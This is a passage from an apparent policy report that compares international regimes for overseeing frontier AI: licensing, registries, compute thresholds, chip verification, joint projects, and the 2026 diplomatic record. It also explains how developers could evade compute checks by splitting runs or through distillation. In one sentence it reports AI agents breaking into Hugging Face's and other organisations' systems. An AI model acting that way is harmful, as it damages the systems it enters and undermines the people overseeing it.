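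Trager and colleagues object to the IAEA model for other reasons. International staff who examine the leading developers closely enough to judge their safety could learn how those developers build their models and pass that on. The IAEA also refers violations to the UN Security Council, where politics slows the response. Belfield hopes remote checks can protect secrets, but says this needs more research and pilot projects.

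American rules have also changed since he wrote in September 2024. The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110, which he could count on then, is no longer in force. An agency that harmonises national rules has fewer to harmonise when the country with the most developers has dropped some of its own.

### Limits on development

Limits on AI development can be absolute or conditional. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a conditional treaty, under which developers may train models above a compute threshold unless auditors find the risk unacceptable. It would cover civilian and military work by both companies and governments. They think it would be effective only if both the United States and China join.

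National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would examine each model at intervals during its development. They would need at least partial access to its inner workings, as well as its answers to users. Accredited private auditors would review the developer's security and management. Cloud companies would have to know who their customers were and report how much computation each one used. If the institutes judged a model too dangerous, the state concerned would have to make the developer pause. International inspectors might help reduce suspicion between rivals, but each state would enforce the treaty at home.

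Scholefield and colleagues set no figure for the threshold and leave the institutes to choose and revise it, so a state would sign before it knew which of its developers the treaty would affect. States that share an aim but cannot yet agree on details could start with a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties and leaves the specifics to later protocols. The UN's 1990s climate convention is the best-known example.

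Other proposals do give figures, which Scholefield and colleagues collect. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would start regulating at 10²¹ FLOP and reserve everything above 10²⁴ for an international consortium. Tolga Bilge would let only a joint laboratory go above 10²³ and prohibit anything above 2.5 × 10²⁵ altogether. The campaign group PauseAI would begin regulating at 10²⁵. The table shows how much hardware these figures imply, using the hypothetical chips from earlier in the report, which each perform 400 trillion operations a second.

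| Threshold (FLOP) | What happens above it | Time for 10,000 chips to reach it | Chips needed to reach it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Regulation begins (Miotti and Wasil) | 4 minutes | 1 (in about a month) |
| 10²³ | Only a joint laboratory may train (Bilge) | 7 hours | 8 |
| 10²⁴ | National licence (Trager and colleagues), or consortium only (Miotti and Wasil) | 3 days | 79 |
| 10²⁵ | Regulation begins (PauseAI) | 29 days | 793 |
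| 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Nobody may train (Bilge) | 72 days | 1,982 |

Bilge's plan would ban the hypothetical training run of 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for everyone, while PauseAI's would regulate it. Belfield gives training compute of 2 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. The lowest threshold would therefore cover GPT-2, and Bilge's ceiling is only slightly above GPT-4's compute.

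A low threshold makes checking much more intrusive. Inspectors enforcing a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP can concentrate on sites with hundreds of chips. At 10²¹ FLOP, a single chip running for a month is enough to break the limit, and a small company or university department could own one.

A high threshold leaves less room for error as methods improve. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that, in computer vision (AI that deals with images), the computation needed to train a given model halved about every six months. If frontier models followed that rate, after two years a run of about 6 × 10²³ FLOP would achieve what now takes 10²⁵. Miotti and Wasil propose that the parties review the threshold at least once a year, but at this pace the computation needed would fall to a quarter between annual reviews. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest that regulators may need to revise such thresholds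 every couple of months. Few treaties could be revised that often unless the parties let a technical body decide.

The treaty's other difficulty is deciding when a model is too dangerous. Britain's own institute has said that current tests cannot certify that a system is safe. The researcher Luca Righetti points out that a model that scores badly on a test of dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that scores well may not be dangerous, because it may answer biology questions very well and still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. Righetti would look for evidence strong enough to persuade politicians to stop a project, such as a controlled trial in which beginners try to make a weapon with and without the model's help.

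As with licensing, much depends on who bears the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues say the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer. But they also say states should pause development if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which puts it on the institutes. An inconclusive result meets neither condition, so the treaty's drafters will have to specify what happens in that case.

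Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that great powers would accept such limits. They reviewed arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and found no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The powers that signed the ban on biological weapons had a better substitute in nuclear weapons. The ban also had no provisions for verification, and the Soviet Union flagrantly violated it. The Outer Space Treaty limited deploying weapons, which is easier to see than developing them. The United States left its treaty with Moscow on missile defences once the technology began to look workable.

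This is a strong reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that limits are impossible. Few technologies are comparable, and Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev made proposals of this kind for nuclear weapons at Reykjavík in 1986. The argument also applies mainly to military work. Emery-Xu and colleagues think limits on companies face smaller political obstacles, and that a government might even welcome an outside monitor who could show rivals that its companies were complying. A treaty that left out the military would be easier to sign, but it would have the same gap as country certification.

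They also warn that limits could make a race worse. If every competitor stops just below the same threshold, each is close to a decisive lead and has a strong reason to cheat. Without limits, one of them might pull so far ahead that the others gave up, and the leader could then be careful without losing its lead. This depends on the leader choosing to slow down once it safely can and on the others accepting defeat, and no one can guarantee either.

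A state's main gain from the treaty is that its rivals have to stop at the same point. Scholefield and colleagues would add trade advantages and a share of AI's benefits, which they consider the most promising incentives. These would matter most to countries with no developers to restrain.

### Joint projects and a monopoly

States can run a project together without forbidding anyone else to compete with it, as in two of the four models in Ho and colleagues' paper. An AI Safety Project would bring leading researchers together to study how to make advanced AI safe, and a Frontier AI Collaborative would give more countries access to advanced systems. In both, governments would pool money and talent, as they do at CERN. These projects bind only the states that take part, and private developers carry on as before, so they may produce useful knowledge but have no power over a dangerous model built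 elsewhere.

Belfield makes a more ambitious proposal for a partnership, led by the United States with its allies and private companies, that would carry out frontier training at facilities with extensive security controls. After a pilot project, the members would invest more, merge their remaining projects into the partnership, and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Members would have access to the chips and share costs that may soon be too high for all but the richest companies and states.

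He argues that such a partnership would be more legitimate, safer and less adversarial than projects run by large technology companies or single states. The comparison with a purely American project is convincing as far as the allies are concerned. But China would see its main rival pool resources with other rich countries and leave negotiations with adversaries until the end. It might well respond with a larger project of its own. If it did, the partnership would have intensified the competition, even though it reduced the number of competitors.

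The most far-reaching option is a monopoly, such as the proposed Multilateral AGI Consortium. Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss the idea more generally and take their model from the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946. That report, written for the American government, recommended that an international body control the world's uranium and thorium, including the mines, because it concluded that a system relying on inspection alone could not provide security.

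The case for a monopoly depends on inspectors needing to know less than they would under a limit on training. Such a limit leaves companies and states with their chips, so inspectors have to find out what each large group of chips is computing. Under a monopoly, only the monopoly holder may have enough chips to build the most advanced systems, so inspectors just have to find out whether anyone else has that many, which is easier.

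Under a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, the owner of the invented site with 10,000 chips could lawfully use all of them to answer customers' questions or to train smaller models. The owner would breach the limit only once a single training run had lasted more than 29 days, and an inspector would have to recognise that run among the permitted work. Under a monopoly, an outsider with a site of that size might be in breach as soon as the chips were installed. If larger projects also get better results for their money, a secret competitor would have little hope of catching up with the monopoly. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that this would deter some cheating without any inspection.

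A monopoly avoids the need for global verification only while dangerous models require a great deal of hardware. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that if a modest model were enough to help someone make a biological weapon, the monopoly's better model would be no protection, and the world would again need some form of global verification. Better training methods would have the same effect, since inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller stocks of chips. Ordinary businesses also need chips to run the models they already use. If those chips were good enough for training, the monopoly would have to take them away or monitor how people used them, and it was supposed to make such monitoring unnecessary.

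The main drawback of a joint project is the loss of sovereignty. Each state would give up its own means of developing a technology that may decide wars, and would depend on an organisation it didn't control. That organisation might take power for itself, or a group of states might capture it and shut the others out. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect poorer countries in particular to hesitate to join. A government that cheated successfully could also gain more than it would under other regimes, because its rivals would have no projects of their own to respond with.

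Two safeguards might make a joint project more acceptable. Researchers are exploring ways to require cryptographic keys, so that a training run could start only if all the major powers agreed. A cruder method is to build the facility where any of those powers could destroy it with conventional weapons. Both safeguards give each power a veto, which protects against capture of the project but also lets any one government halt it for reasons unrelated to safety.

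Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is too early to say whether a monopoly, verified limits or a non-proliferation regime is most feasible. Under a non-proliferation regime, a few powers keep the technology and stop it from spreading, while other countries get economic benefits in return for going without it.

### How far the nuclear analogy goes

Belfield's agency, his chip agreement and the idea of a monopoly all borrow from the control of nuclear technology. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from that history. Most of the works that discuss an "IAEA for AI" also stress its limits. Software is harder to track than uranium, AI changes faster than institutions, and private companies lead its development. Governments also disagree about the risks of AI, whereas the atomic bomb's destructive power was clear after Hiroshima.

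Belfield replies that training a model requires expensive machines and a great deal of electricity, which inspectors can detect, even if the trained model is intangible. He also sees remarkable agreement among the leading states that frontier AI could threaten national security, and he expects testing to provide evidence where scientists still disagree.

His answer about hardware is the better of the two, although it covers little beyond training. Someone who copies a model's weights gets the trained model without needing the hardware that trained it, and nuclear technology has no direct equivalent. His answer about agreement conflates recognizing the danger with accepting limits. Governments may agree that AI is dangerous in the hands of others and still refuse limits on themselves.

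A more basic problem with the analogy is who gets inspected. Under the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections to show that they are not building any. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the great powers have never submitted to anything as invasive. The most dangerous AI work is going on in the United States and China, so a faithful copy of the nuclear system would send inspectors to nearly every country except those two. Nuclear history is therefore a fairly good guide to preventing the spread of a technology, but it offers much less support for regimes that restrain the countries already in the lead.

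An offer that sounds fair can still fail. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, under which an international body would have taken over all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues, cited by Hatz, conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They argue that the NPT became possible two decades later because by then the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. Beijing would view Belfield's allied partnership and chip agreement with the same suspicion if the United States proposed them while it was ahead in AI.

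Hatz argues that the nuclear analogy is useful even where AI and nuclear technology differ, because it gives researchers a vocabulary for rivalry and deterrence, helps them learn from what has failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss seriously. The review supports this as a description of how scholars use the analogy, but it cannot show that the analogy leads to better policy, because Hatz selected only works that drew recommendations from nuclear history. Several of these works propose combining features of different institutions, or predict a regime complex, meaning a set of overlapping international regimes with no single authority over them.

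A negotiator can use nuclear history in the same limited way, to find objections that a proposal should be tested against, such as that a rival would see it as an attempt to lock in someone's lead. There has been only one nuclear age, so its history is a poor basis for forecasts.

### The six regimes side by side

The table describes how each regime is meant to work if the necessary states join and the checks are technically possible. Coverage is the share of frontier AI development that a regime reaches. Intrusiveness is how much outsiders learn about a developer or a state.

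| Regime | Coverage | Intrusiveness | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| National licensing | Developers in one state, and foreign companies that sell there | High for developers, who must open their models to the national regulator; other governments see nothing | The regulator can refuse, suspend or withdraw permission |
| International registry | Developers in all member states | Low: basic facts about each model, with sensitive details open to a few officials | None to stop a model; members punish missing or false entries under their own laws |
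| Certification of countries | Civilian AI in certified states, with pressure on others through trade | Moderate: auditors examine the national regulator and monitor companies only if the state asks | The organisation withholds the certificate, and members restrict trade |
| Inspection agency with a chip agreement | Large training sites in member states, with pressure on countries that import chips | High: remote checks on chips, later visits to data centres | The agency reports breaches, and members refuse to supply advanced chips |
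| Conditional limits on development | All models above the threshold in member states, including military ones | Very high: government testers examine models during training | Member states must pause a project that testers find too dangerous |
| Joint project or monopoly | A joint project covers only its participants; a monopoly covers all of the most advanced development | Low for a joint project; under a monopoly, inspectors look for large stocks of chips but need not know their use | A joint project has none over outsiders; a monopoly has the sole right to build, and states give up theirs |

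## Which regimes are feasible

An oversight regime has to pass separate tests of technical, administrative and political feasibility. A treaty with wide support is still infeasible if it depends on a measuring device that isn't available.

Feasibility also depends on which states take part. A registry among allies needs weaker checks than one that includes both the United States and China. Anyone applying the tests should first list the states that the regime must include.

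### What each regime has to verify

The technical test starts with the facts that someone must be able to confirm:

- a developer's filing is complete and true;
- a test result is genuine, meaning that the testers had the model the developer will release and ran the test as described;
- a declared training run was no larger than the developer said;
- nobody carried out a large run in secret.

A registry depends mostly on accurate filings, but it also needs a way to find hidden training runs. Licensing also requires checking test results and the size of declared runs, although the regulator is checking companies under its own law and can send officials to their offices. Certification leaves these checks to national regulators and audits the regulators. An inspection agency has to measure runs in states that may obstruct it. Limits on development require all four kinds of check, while a monopoly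 depends almost entirely on finding hidden runs or the chips for them.

Checking a company is much easier than checking a state. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* distinguishes three kinds of opponent. Companies that want to avoid fees or reports will mostly attack software, for example by disguising a training run as other work, and existing protections can in principle stop most of these attacks. Well-funded groups in permissive countries can use commercial laboratory tools to extract secrets from a chip. States can rewire a chip's circuits, but only one chip at a time, so the greater danger is that a state plants a back door at the factory. The survey concludes that, because no chip can withstand every attack, governments should aim for chips that reveal tampering, which is the approach the IAEA takes with nuclear equipment.

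### What hardware can already show

The same survey, published in April 2026, rates 20 mechanisms by readiness. In the table, "ready" means that working systems or prototypes exist. "Near" means that the mechanism needs engineering work but no new research. "Research" means that the idea is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means that it is only a concept. A mechanism has two ratings when a simple version is further along than a demanding one. The ratings are one author's reading of published work, and secret programmes may be further ahead.

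| Mechanism | Readiness |
|---|---|
| **Monitoring** | |
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Ready |
| Software that recognises AI training by its pattern of activity | Ready with cooperative providers; near against evasion |
| Identity checks on customers who rent many chips | Near |
| Electricity monitoring | Ready for rough detection; near for telling AI from other work |
| Counters on the chip that add up FLOP | Research |
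| Locating chips by signal delay | Near in software; research for tamper-resistant hardware |
| Chip registry and supply-chain tracking | Near; analysis of customs data is ready |
| **Verification** | |
| Secure zones on the chip that prove what it ran | Research |
| Proof of training, from saved snapshots of the model | Research |
| A sealed "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip | Research |
| Remote checks of a chip's cryptographic certificate | Near on commercial systems; research against hostile states |
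| Keys that several governments must turn together | Speculative |
| Physical inspection | Ready |
| **Enforcement** | |
| Cloud companies refusing service | Ready |
| Limits on the links between chips | Near for limits on cluster size; speculative on the chip |
| Off-switches built into chips | Research |
| Slowing or disabling chips remotely | Research technically; speculative politically |
| Export controls on chips | Ready |
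| Compute licensing and registration | Ready for reporting; research for enforcement by hardware |
| Controls on chipmaking equipment | Ready for monitoring and equipment bans; near for wider production controls |

The mechanisms that are ready to use suit a national regulator. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. However, each company's records cover only its own customers, and they do not cover developers that own their data centres.

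Software that recognises AI training has reached 95% accuracy in tests with cooperative providers, but when training is rare, most of the jobs it flags can be false alarms. Suppose a cloud company runs 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 are AI training, and the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It will flag 19 of the 20 training jobs, but also 49 of the 980 others. Only 28% of the flagged jobs will be training, and someone will have to investigate the false alarms too. Nobody has tested systematically how far the accuracy falls when customers try to deceive the software, and no published study gives the rate of false alarms for detection by electricity use.

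A developer can also split a training run into smaller jobs that each fall below a threshold. The survey cites a calculation that the 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP used to train BLOOM, an open language model, could pass as 58 separate jobs of 10²² FLOP each. The invented run of 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would need only four pieces to stay below a threshold of 10²⁵. If four cloud companies each host one piece and do not share records, none of them sees a reportable run. A developer can also avoid a threshold through distillation, by training a large model, never releasing it, and using its answers to train a smaller one that falls below the threshold.

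Physical inspection is the only verification mechanism with a full "ready" rating. Inspectors can't be everywhere, but counting chips helps them more than the survey's emphasis on meters might suggest, because the number of chips at a site limits how much computing it can do. For example, a site with fewer than 793 of the hypothetical chips cannot reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, so inspectors can set it aside unless its owner is pooling chips with others. At larger sites, they also need to know what the chips were computing.

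They need a meter for that, and engineers have proposed three designs. The first spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip. Each circuit uses about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would take up 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Disabling every circuit would be hard, but all of them are physically exposed. The second design puts a single guarantee processor in a sealed case next to the AI chip, which is easier to protect but creates a single point of failure. The third and cheapest design reuses the H100's existing performance counters, which Nvidia built for finding faults. The survey ranks them as the weakest protection against a hostile owner, who could reach them through the chip's control software.

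The other tools for inspecting large runs are no further along. Secure zones could prove, without revealing the model, that a particular safety test ran and gave a particular result, but on current chips they work for only one processor at a time, and frontier training uses thousands. Under proof of training, the developer saves snapshots of the model as it learns, and an inspector later reruns a few stretches of training to check whether each leads from one snapshot to the next. Researchers have not yet shown that these protocols are secure.

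Locating a chip looks more achievable. A trusted server sends the chip a puzzle and times the answer. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes less than 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. The survey cites an estimate that a few dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Knowing where a chip is would help to enforce a chip agreement, but it would not show what the chip is doing.

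The mechanisms that a treaty between rivals needs most are therefore the least mature. The survey cites estimates of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip tools and another four years before enough chips contain them. If work began in 2026, the tools would be widespread enough between about 2032 and 2034. Governments can impose them only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and according to the survey, that leverage is likely to fade between 2032 and 2036. If it fades in 2032, governments would lose the power to require the tools by the time enough chips contain them.

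Distributed training could close the gap sooner. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread over several continents and linked by ordinary internet connections. These models are small by frontier standards, and it is unclear whether the method can scale to the largest training runs. If it can, those runs may not need a large site that inspectors could visit.

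### Staff, budgets and powers

A regime also needs people to run it. The administrative test covers how many cases the office will receive each year, how many days of skilled work each one takes, who pays, and what the office can legally demand.

In the invented choice between licensing and a registry, the two regimes would need very different numbers of staff. The UN's scientific panel counted 107 notable AI models for 2025. If each needed a registry entry that took an official two days to check, the work would take 214 working days, or about one full-time post. If each needed a licence that took six testers 30 working days, the work would take 19,260 days, or about 88 full-time testers at 220 working days a year. A high threshold would exclude many of the 107 models and reduce the number of testers, but licensing updated versions would increase it. The registry would also need investigators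 to find missing entries, because its one official could check only those that arrived.

The existing testing bodies started with very different budgets. In 2023 the British government gave an initial £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in its spending law for 2024. For 88 testers, $10 million would be about $114,000 each to cover salary, computing and offices. The British sum would pay for much more, but it was a starting grant and does not show what permanent licensing would cost.

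Some regimes need legal powers, which more money would not provide. Britain's institute tests models before release by agreement with developers, not under a statute, and the current American process is also voluntary. Both countries can build up expertise this way. A licensing authority would need the right to demand the model, see how the developer trained it and stop a release. An international inspector would need a treaty and a national law in each member state just to enter a building.

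Small countries can pool some of the work. On 12 November 2026 British and Norwegian ministers said their AI institutes would share knowledge of the capabilities and risks of advanced systems, as well as good practice in testing. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) commits them only to "explore" collaboration and gives no budget. For poorer countries, even attending meetings can be too expensive, which Zambia gave as its reason for abstaining in a UN vote the same month.

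### What governments have agreed to

For the political test, it helps to distinguish whether a government objects to a regime's substance, its forum, or whoever proposed it. An objection to the forum can disappear if the same rules appear in another forum. The records of votes and signatures from 2026 are useful mainly because outsiders can use them to tell these objections apart.

On 21 September, Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway and President Alexander Stubb of Finland launched the broadest statement in favour of international oversight, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. It asks companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification and call states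 together when models cross certain capability thresholds. Støre compared the institution to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

The first signatories were 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. As Hindustan Times points out, the Call is not binding, sets up no agency and leaves the thresholds open. The United States, China, Britain and France were missing at the launch. By the UN panel's count, at most 12% of the notable models of 2025 came from the signatories' jurisdictions, so most of the laboratories that worry them are outside their control.

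Critics of the Call include Matthias Spielkamp, head of the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, who says that a world agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on undisturbed. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws, with prison terms for executives and fines in the billions, as cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports. This is a fair objection to waiting for a treaty, but it is weaker against negotiating one, since governments can enforce existing law during the talks.

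The United States objects to both the substance and the forum. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved the scientific panel on AI over strong US objections, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Shorouk News' *الموافقة على لجنة أممية لبحث تأثير الذكاء الاصطناعي رغم اعتراض أمريكا* reports that the vote was 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States. It also reports that an American representative called the panel a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and said her country would not hand authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. A government that rejects a panel that can only write reports is very unlikely to accept inspectors from the same organisation.

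China takes the opposite position in public. At a Security Council meeting in September, its representative called for restrictions and close cooperation on safety, while the American representative rejected global governance of AI, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be based in Shanghai, and stressed that AI should not become exclusive to a few countries and companies. He did not offer to let foreigners inspect Chinese developers. Support for such a body shows that a state wants access to the technology, but not whether it would accept limits.

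The United States has been more willing to talk to China alone. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reported that senior officials from the two countries pledged further talks on AI safety on 20 September, days before President Trump met President Xi Jinping. After the summit, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". A channel like this lets one government warn the other when something has gone wrong, but it doesn't let either check what the other is building. It could therefore support an early-warning regime long before it could support limits.

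The American government prefers voluntary promises from companies at home as well. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

France had stayed out of the September Call, but seven weeks later President Emmanuel Macron launched his own, the Paris Call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) begins by citing a "shared interest and common responsibility" in building AI that is safe and widely available. Teige (2026), in *Finland's AI Safety Push*, reports that supporters pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic,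 Microsoft and Mistral signed and promised mechanisms for shutting systems down, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The French safety group CeSIA replied that the text lacks enforcement power.

In a video message to a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the declaration, and that companies should have to agree to its principles before they can enter a market. That would bring the declaration closer to a licensing system, which might make it enforceable, but each government would have to pass its own law first. The summit, which the UN and Barbados held jointly, ended with a request that member states begin discussing a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. dpa-AFX quotes the UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, as saying that governments are too often "playing catch-up". The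 request commits nobody to a result, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

In late November the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a Russian draft about the UN's role in AI by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing a UN press release, reports 47 abstentions, while CNews reports 42. 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors and reports that Brazil, India and China voted in favour.

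The draft affirms the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI and supports the scientific panel and a global dialogue that already exist. The reasons that states gave for their votes had little to do with the dangers of frontier models:

- The United States said that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.
- Ireland, speaking for the EU, said that it departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process before the real discussions had begun.
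- Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural.
- Russia denied that the draft duplicated other work, and its diplomats accused Western states of resisting wider access to the technology.
- Cuba said that developing countries need a real part in making the rules.
- Mexico voted in favour but asked states to respect the mandates that the panel and the dialogue already have.

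The 57 votes against were not all votes against international oversight. Norway, Canada and Australia voted against the draft, though all three had signed the Call for Control two months earlier. America's European allies had also voted for the scientific panel in February. Most of these countries objected to the text or its sponsor. The 79 votes in favour do not show that those states would open their data centres. The full Assembly was to consider the draft in December, and its resolutions on such subjects are recommendations.

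The campaign Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) urged governments to agree on international limits for AI by the end of 2026. None of the texts that governments adopted between July and November contains a binding limit. Limits on military AI are even further away. 72news.ru reports that UN discussion of rules for AI weapons has been delayed until 2028, and that Russia sees no reason for additional restrictions on military AI.

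### Leicht's case that the window has closed

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, thinks this record was predictable. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, written before the incidents of 2026, he argues that states will almost certainly not build meaningful institutions before advanced AI causes serious trouble. His argument has three parts.

The United States can regulate its own developers and wants little from other countries on AI, so it has no reason to make concessions. A Chinese proposal without American support will fail, because countries that join it risk losing access to American chips and models. Verification would expose secrets that both countries guard closely. Other governments have too little expertise and leverage to force an agreement.

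Leicht also doubts that governments share a view of how important AI is. In his example, the United States divided the world into tiers for access to advanced chips, and countries such as India did not fight hard for a better tier. If they had understood what was at stake, he argues, they would have threatened and bargained.

Finally, treaties take a long time to negotiate, and opinions about AI change quickly. A negotiation that starts with deepfakes may end up being about national security, and by then ministers may no longer trust what their technical staff agreed to. Leicht says the EU's AI Act nearly failed for this reason. It began as a technical law about product markets and turned into a political argument about the economy halfway through.

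Leicht expects states to act only in response to events, through narrow, hurried agreements. His model is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which dealt with one danger from one country and had the support of the United States, China and Russia. He also cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The naval race had continued for four years after the First World War, until Britain could no longer afford it and the United States no longer needed it.

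Much of what happened in 2026 supports him. American votes and speeches at the UN closely match his account of American interests. According to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, the leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme in June that would give other countries access to advanced American models. This is the sort of transaction he predicted. In the November vote, states split over sponsorship and procedure.

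Leicht's claim that a wake-up call was becoming less likely has held up less well. After AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face and other organisations in the summer, 20 countries asked for an institution that can verify compliance, and the two leading powers agreed to talk about incidents. The governments he described as uninformed and uninterested wrote the Call for Control themselves, though they still lack leverage over the developers, as he argued.

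The events also fit Leicht's own alternative quite well. The texts of autumn 2026 came quickly, followed an alarm and dealt mainly with testing and incidents. But his account still leaves room for preparation. He wants experts to keep short proposals ready that ministers can adopt separately, and he warns that leaders in a crisis may ignore experts, as they did at Versailles in 1919.

### Now, after investment, or after a shock

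We can sort the results of the three tests by what each regime lacks. A regime is feasible now if the tools exist and the states it needs are willing. It is feasible after investment if money, staff and engineering would supply what is missing and no necessary government has to abandon a position it has defended in public. If one does, the regime is feasible only after a shock, such as a grave accident or a race that has become too expensive.

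| Regime | Technical | Administrative | Political | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National licensing | Testing, records and inspection are available at home | Needs dozens of testers and a statute | Needs one legislature | Now for a basic scheme; after investment for thorough testing |
| International registry | Filings are easy to handle; hidden runs are hard to find | A small office, plus investigators | Incident sharing has support; the United States resists UN bodies | Now among willing states; after a shock with every frontier state |
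| Certification of countries | Auditors need no new technology | Many states have no regulator to audit | Trade penalties against the United States or China lack credibility | After investment among allies |
| Inspection with a chip agreement | Visits are possible; chip registries are near; meters need research | Needs a large trained staff and rights of entry | Needs American enforcement | After investment and a shock |
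| Conditional limits on development | Inspectors can rule out small sites but cannot yet meter large ones | Needs strong testing bodies in every frontier state | The United States rejects global governance of AI | After investment and a shock |
| Joint safety research | Little to verify | Needs money and researchers | Binds only those who join | Now |
| Monopoly | Shared keys are speculative | Needs an organisation larger than any existing one in the field | The leading states would give up their own projects | After a shock, if at all |

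Several regimes need both investment and a shock, and the investment has to come first. A disaster can change a government's mind in a week, but it cannot put meters into chips that factories have already shipped. If the engineering began only after a shock in 2028, inspectors would not have the tools until about 2034. States that want limits to be available in a crisis therefore have to fund the research while the limits still look politically impossible. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends this course and advises governments not to pass laws that assume the devices already exist. It also recommends starting work now on common standards that rivals could adopt separately, covering chip registries and customer checks by cloud companies.

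One common error in judging the political test is to treat a signature as compliance. A company that signs the Paris Call has promised to be able to shut a system down, but an outsider still needs to know who will test the shutdown mechanism, how often, and what follows if it fails. Even a legal duty may not ensure compliance, as OpenAI's unreported incident at RubyGems suggests. A law is better evidence than a signature, a funded office is better still, and a passed inspection is the best of these. Compliance can also end. Leicht notes that the Iran nuclear deal did not last, even though Iran mostly kept to it.

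It is also a mistake to treat today's refusal as permanent. France was missing from one declaration and led another seven weeks later, and in 1922 the naval powers signed a treaty they would not have signed in 1919. Whether a government can be persuaded depends on why it refuses. If it fears for its secrets, better verification may win it over. The United States has a different reason, which verification would not address. Trump told the UN that his country is well ahead of China and everyone else in AI and means to stay there. That position could change if the lead disappeared or became too costly to keep, or if an accident at home made it look dangerous. A government that plans around American participation should say which of these it is counting on.

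## Which regimes cannot be run together

Two oversight regimes are incompatible only when one rules out the other or stops it from working. Officials often use "incompatible" more loosely, for proposals that overlap in scope, duplicate work or cost too much to run together.

### Overlap, duplication and cost

Regimes overlap when they cover the same models or developers. *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) lists four international bodies that have worked on AI standards, including the International Organization for Standardization and the International Telecommunication Union. Companies can choose whichever body suits them, a practice known as forum shopping, which weakens the authority of all four. But all four can still publish standards, and a company could follow every set.

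Duplication occurs when two regimes do the same work, as when two agencies test the same model for the same dangers. It is often wasteful, although a second test may catch something the first missed.

Cost is a separate problem. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) describes "treaty congestion" in environmental law, where hundreds of agreements each have their own meetings, reports and staff. Poorer countries struggle to keep up. A richer partner could solve that problem by paying, but paying would not remove a conflict between two regimes.

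One way to tell whether two regimes are incompatible or just too expensive to run together is to imagine that someone else pays for both. If the difficulty disappears, the only obstacle was cost. This test can mislead when a regime needs people who couldn't be trained in time, however much money was spent.

Before testing whether regimes conflict, governments should also write down the minimum each one must achieve. For example, a registry might count as working only if it covers four-fifths of the training runs above its threshold. Without such a minimum, a negotiator can present any inconvenience as a conflict. Whether regimes conflict also depends on which countries take part. A registry among ten allies could coexist with a ban on chip exports to China, but the same ban might cause a registry that needed Chinese entries to fail.

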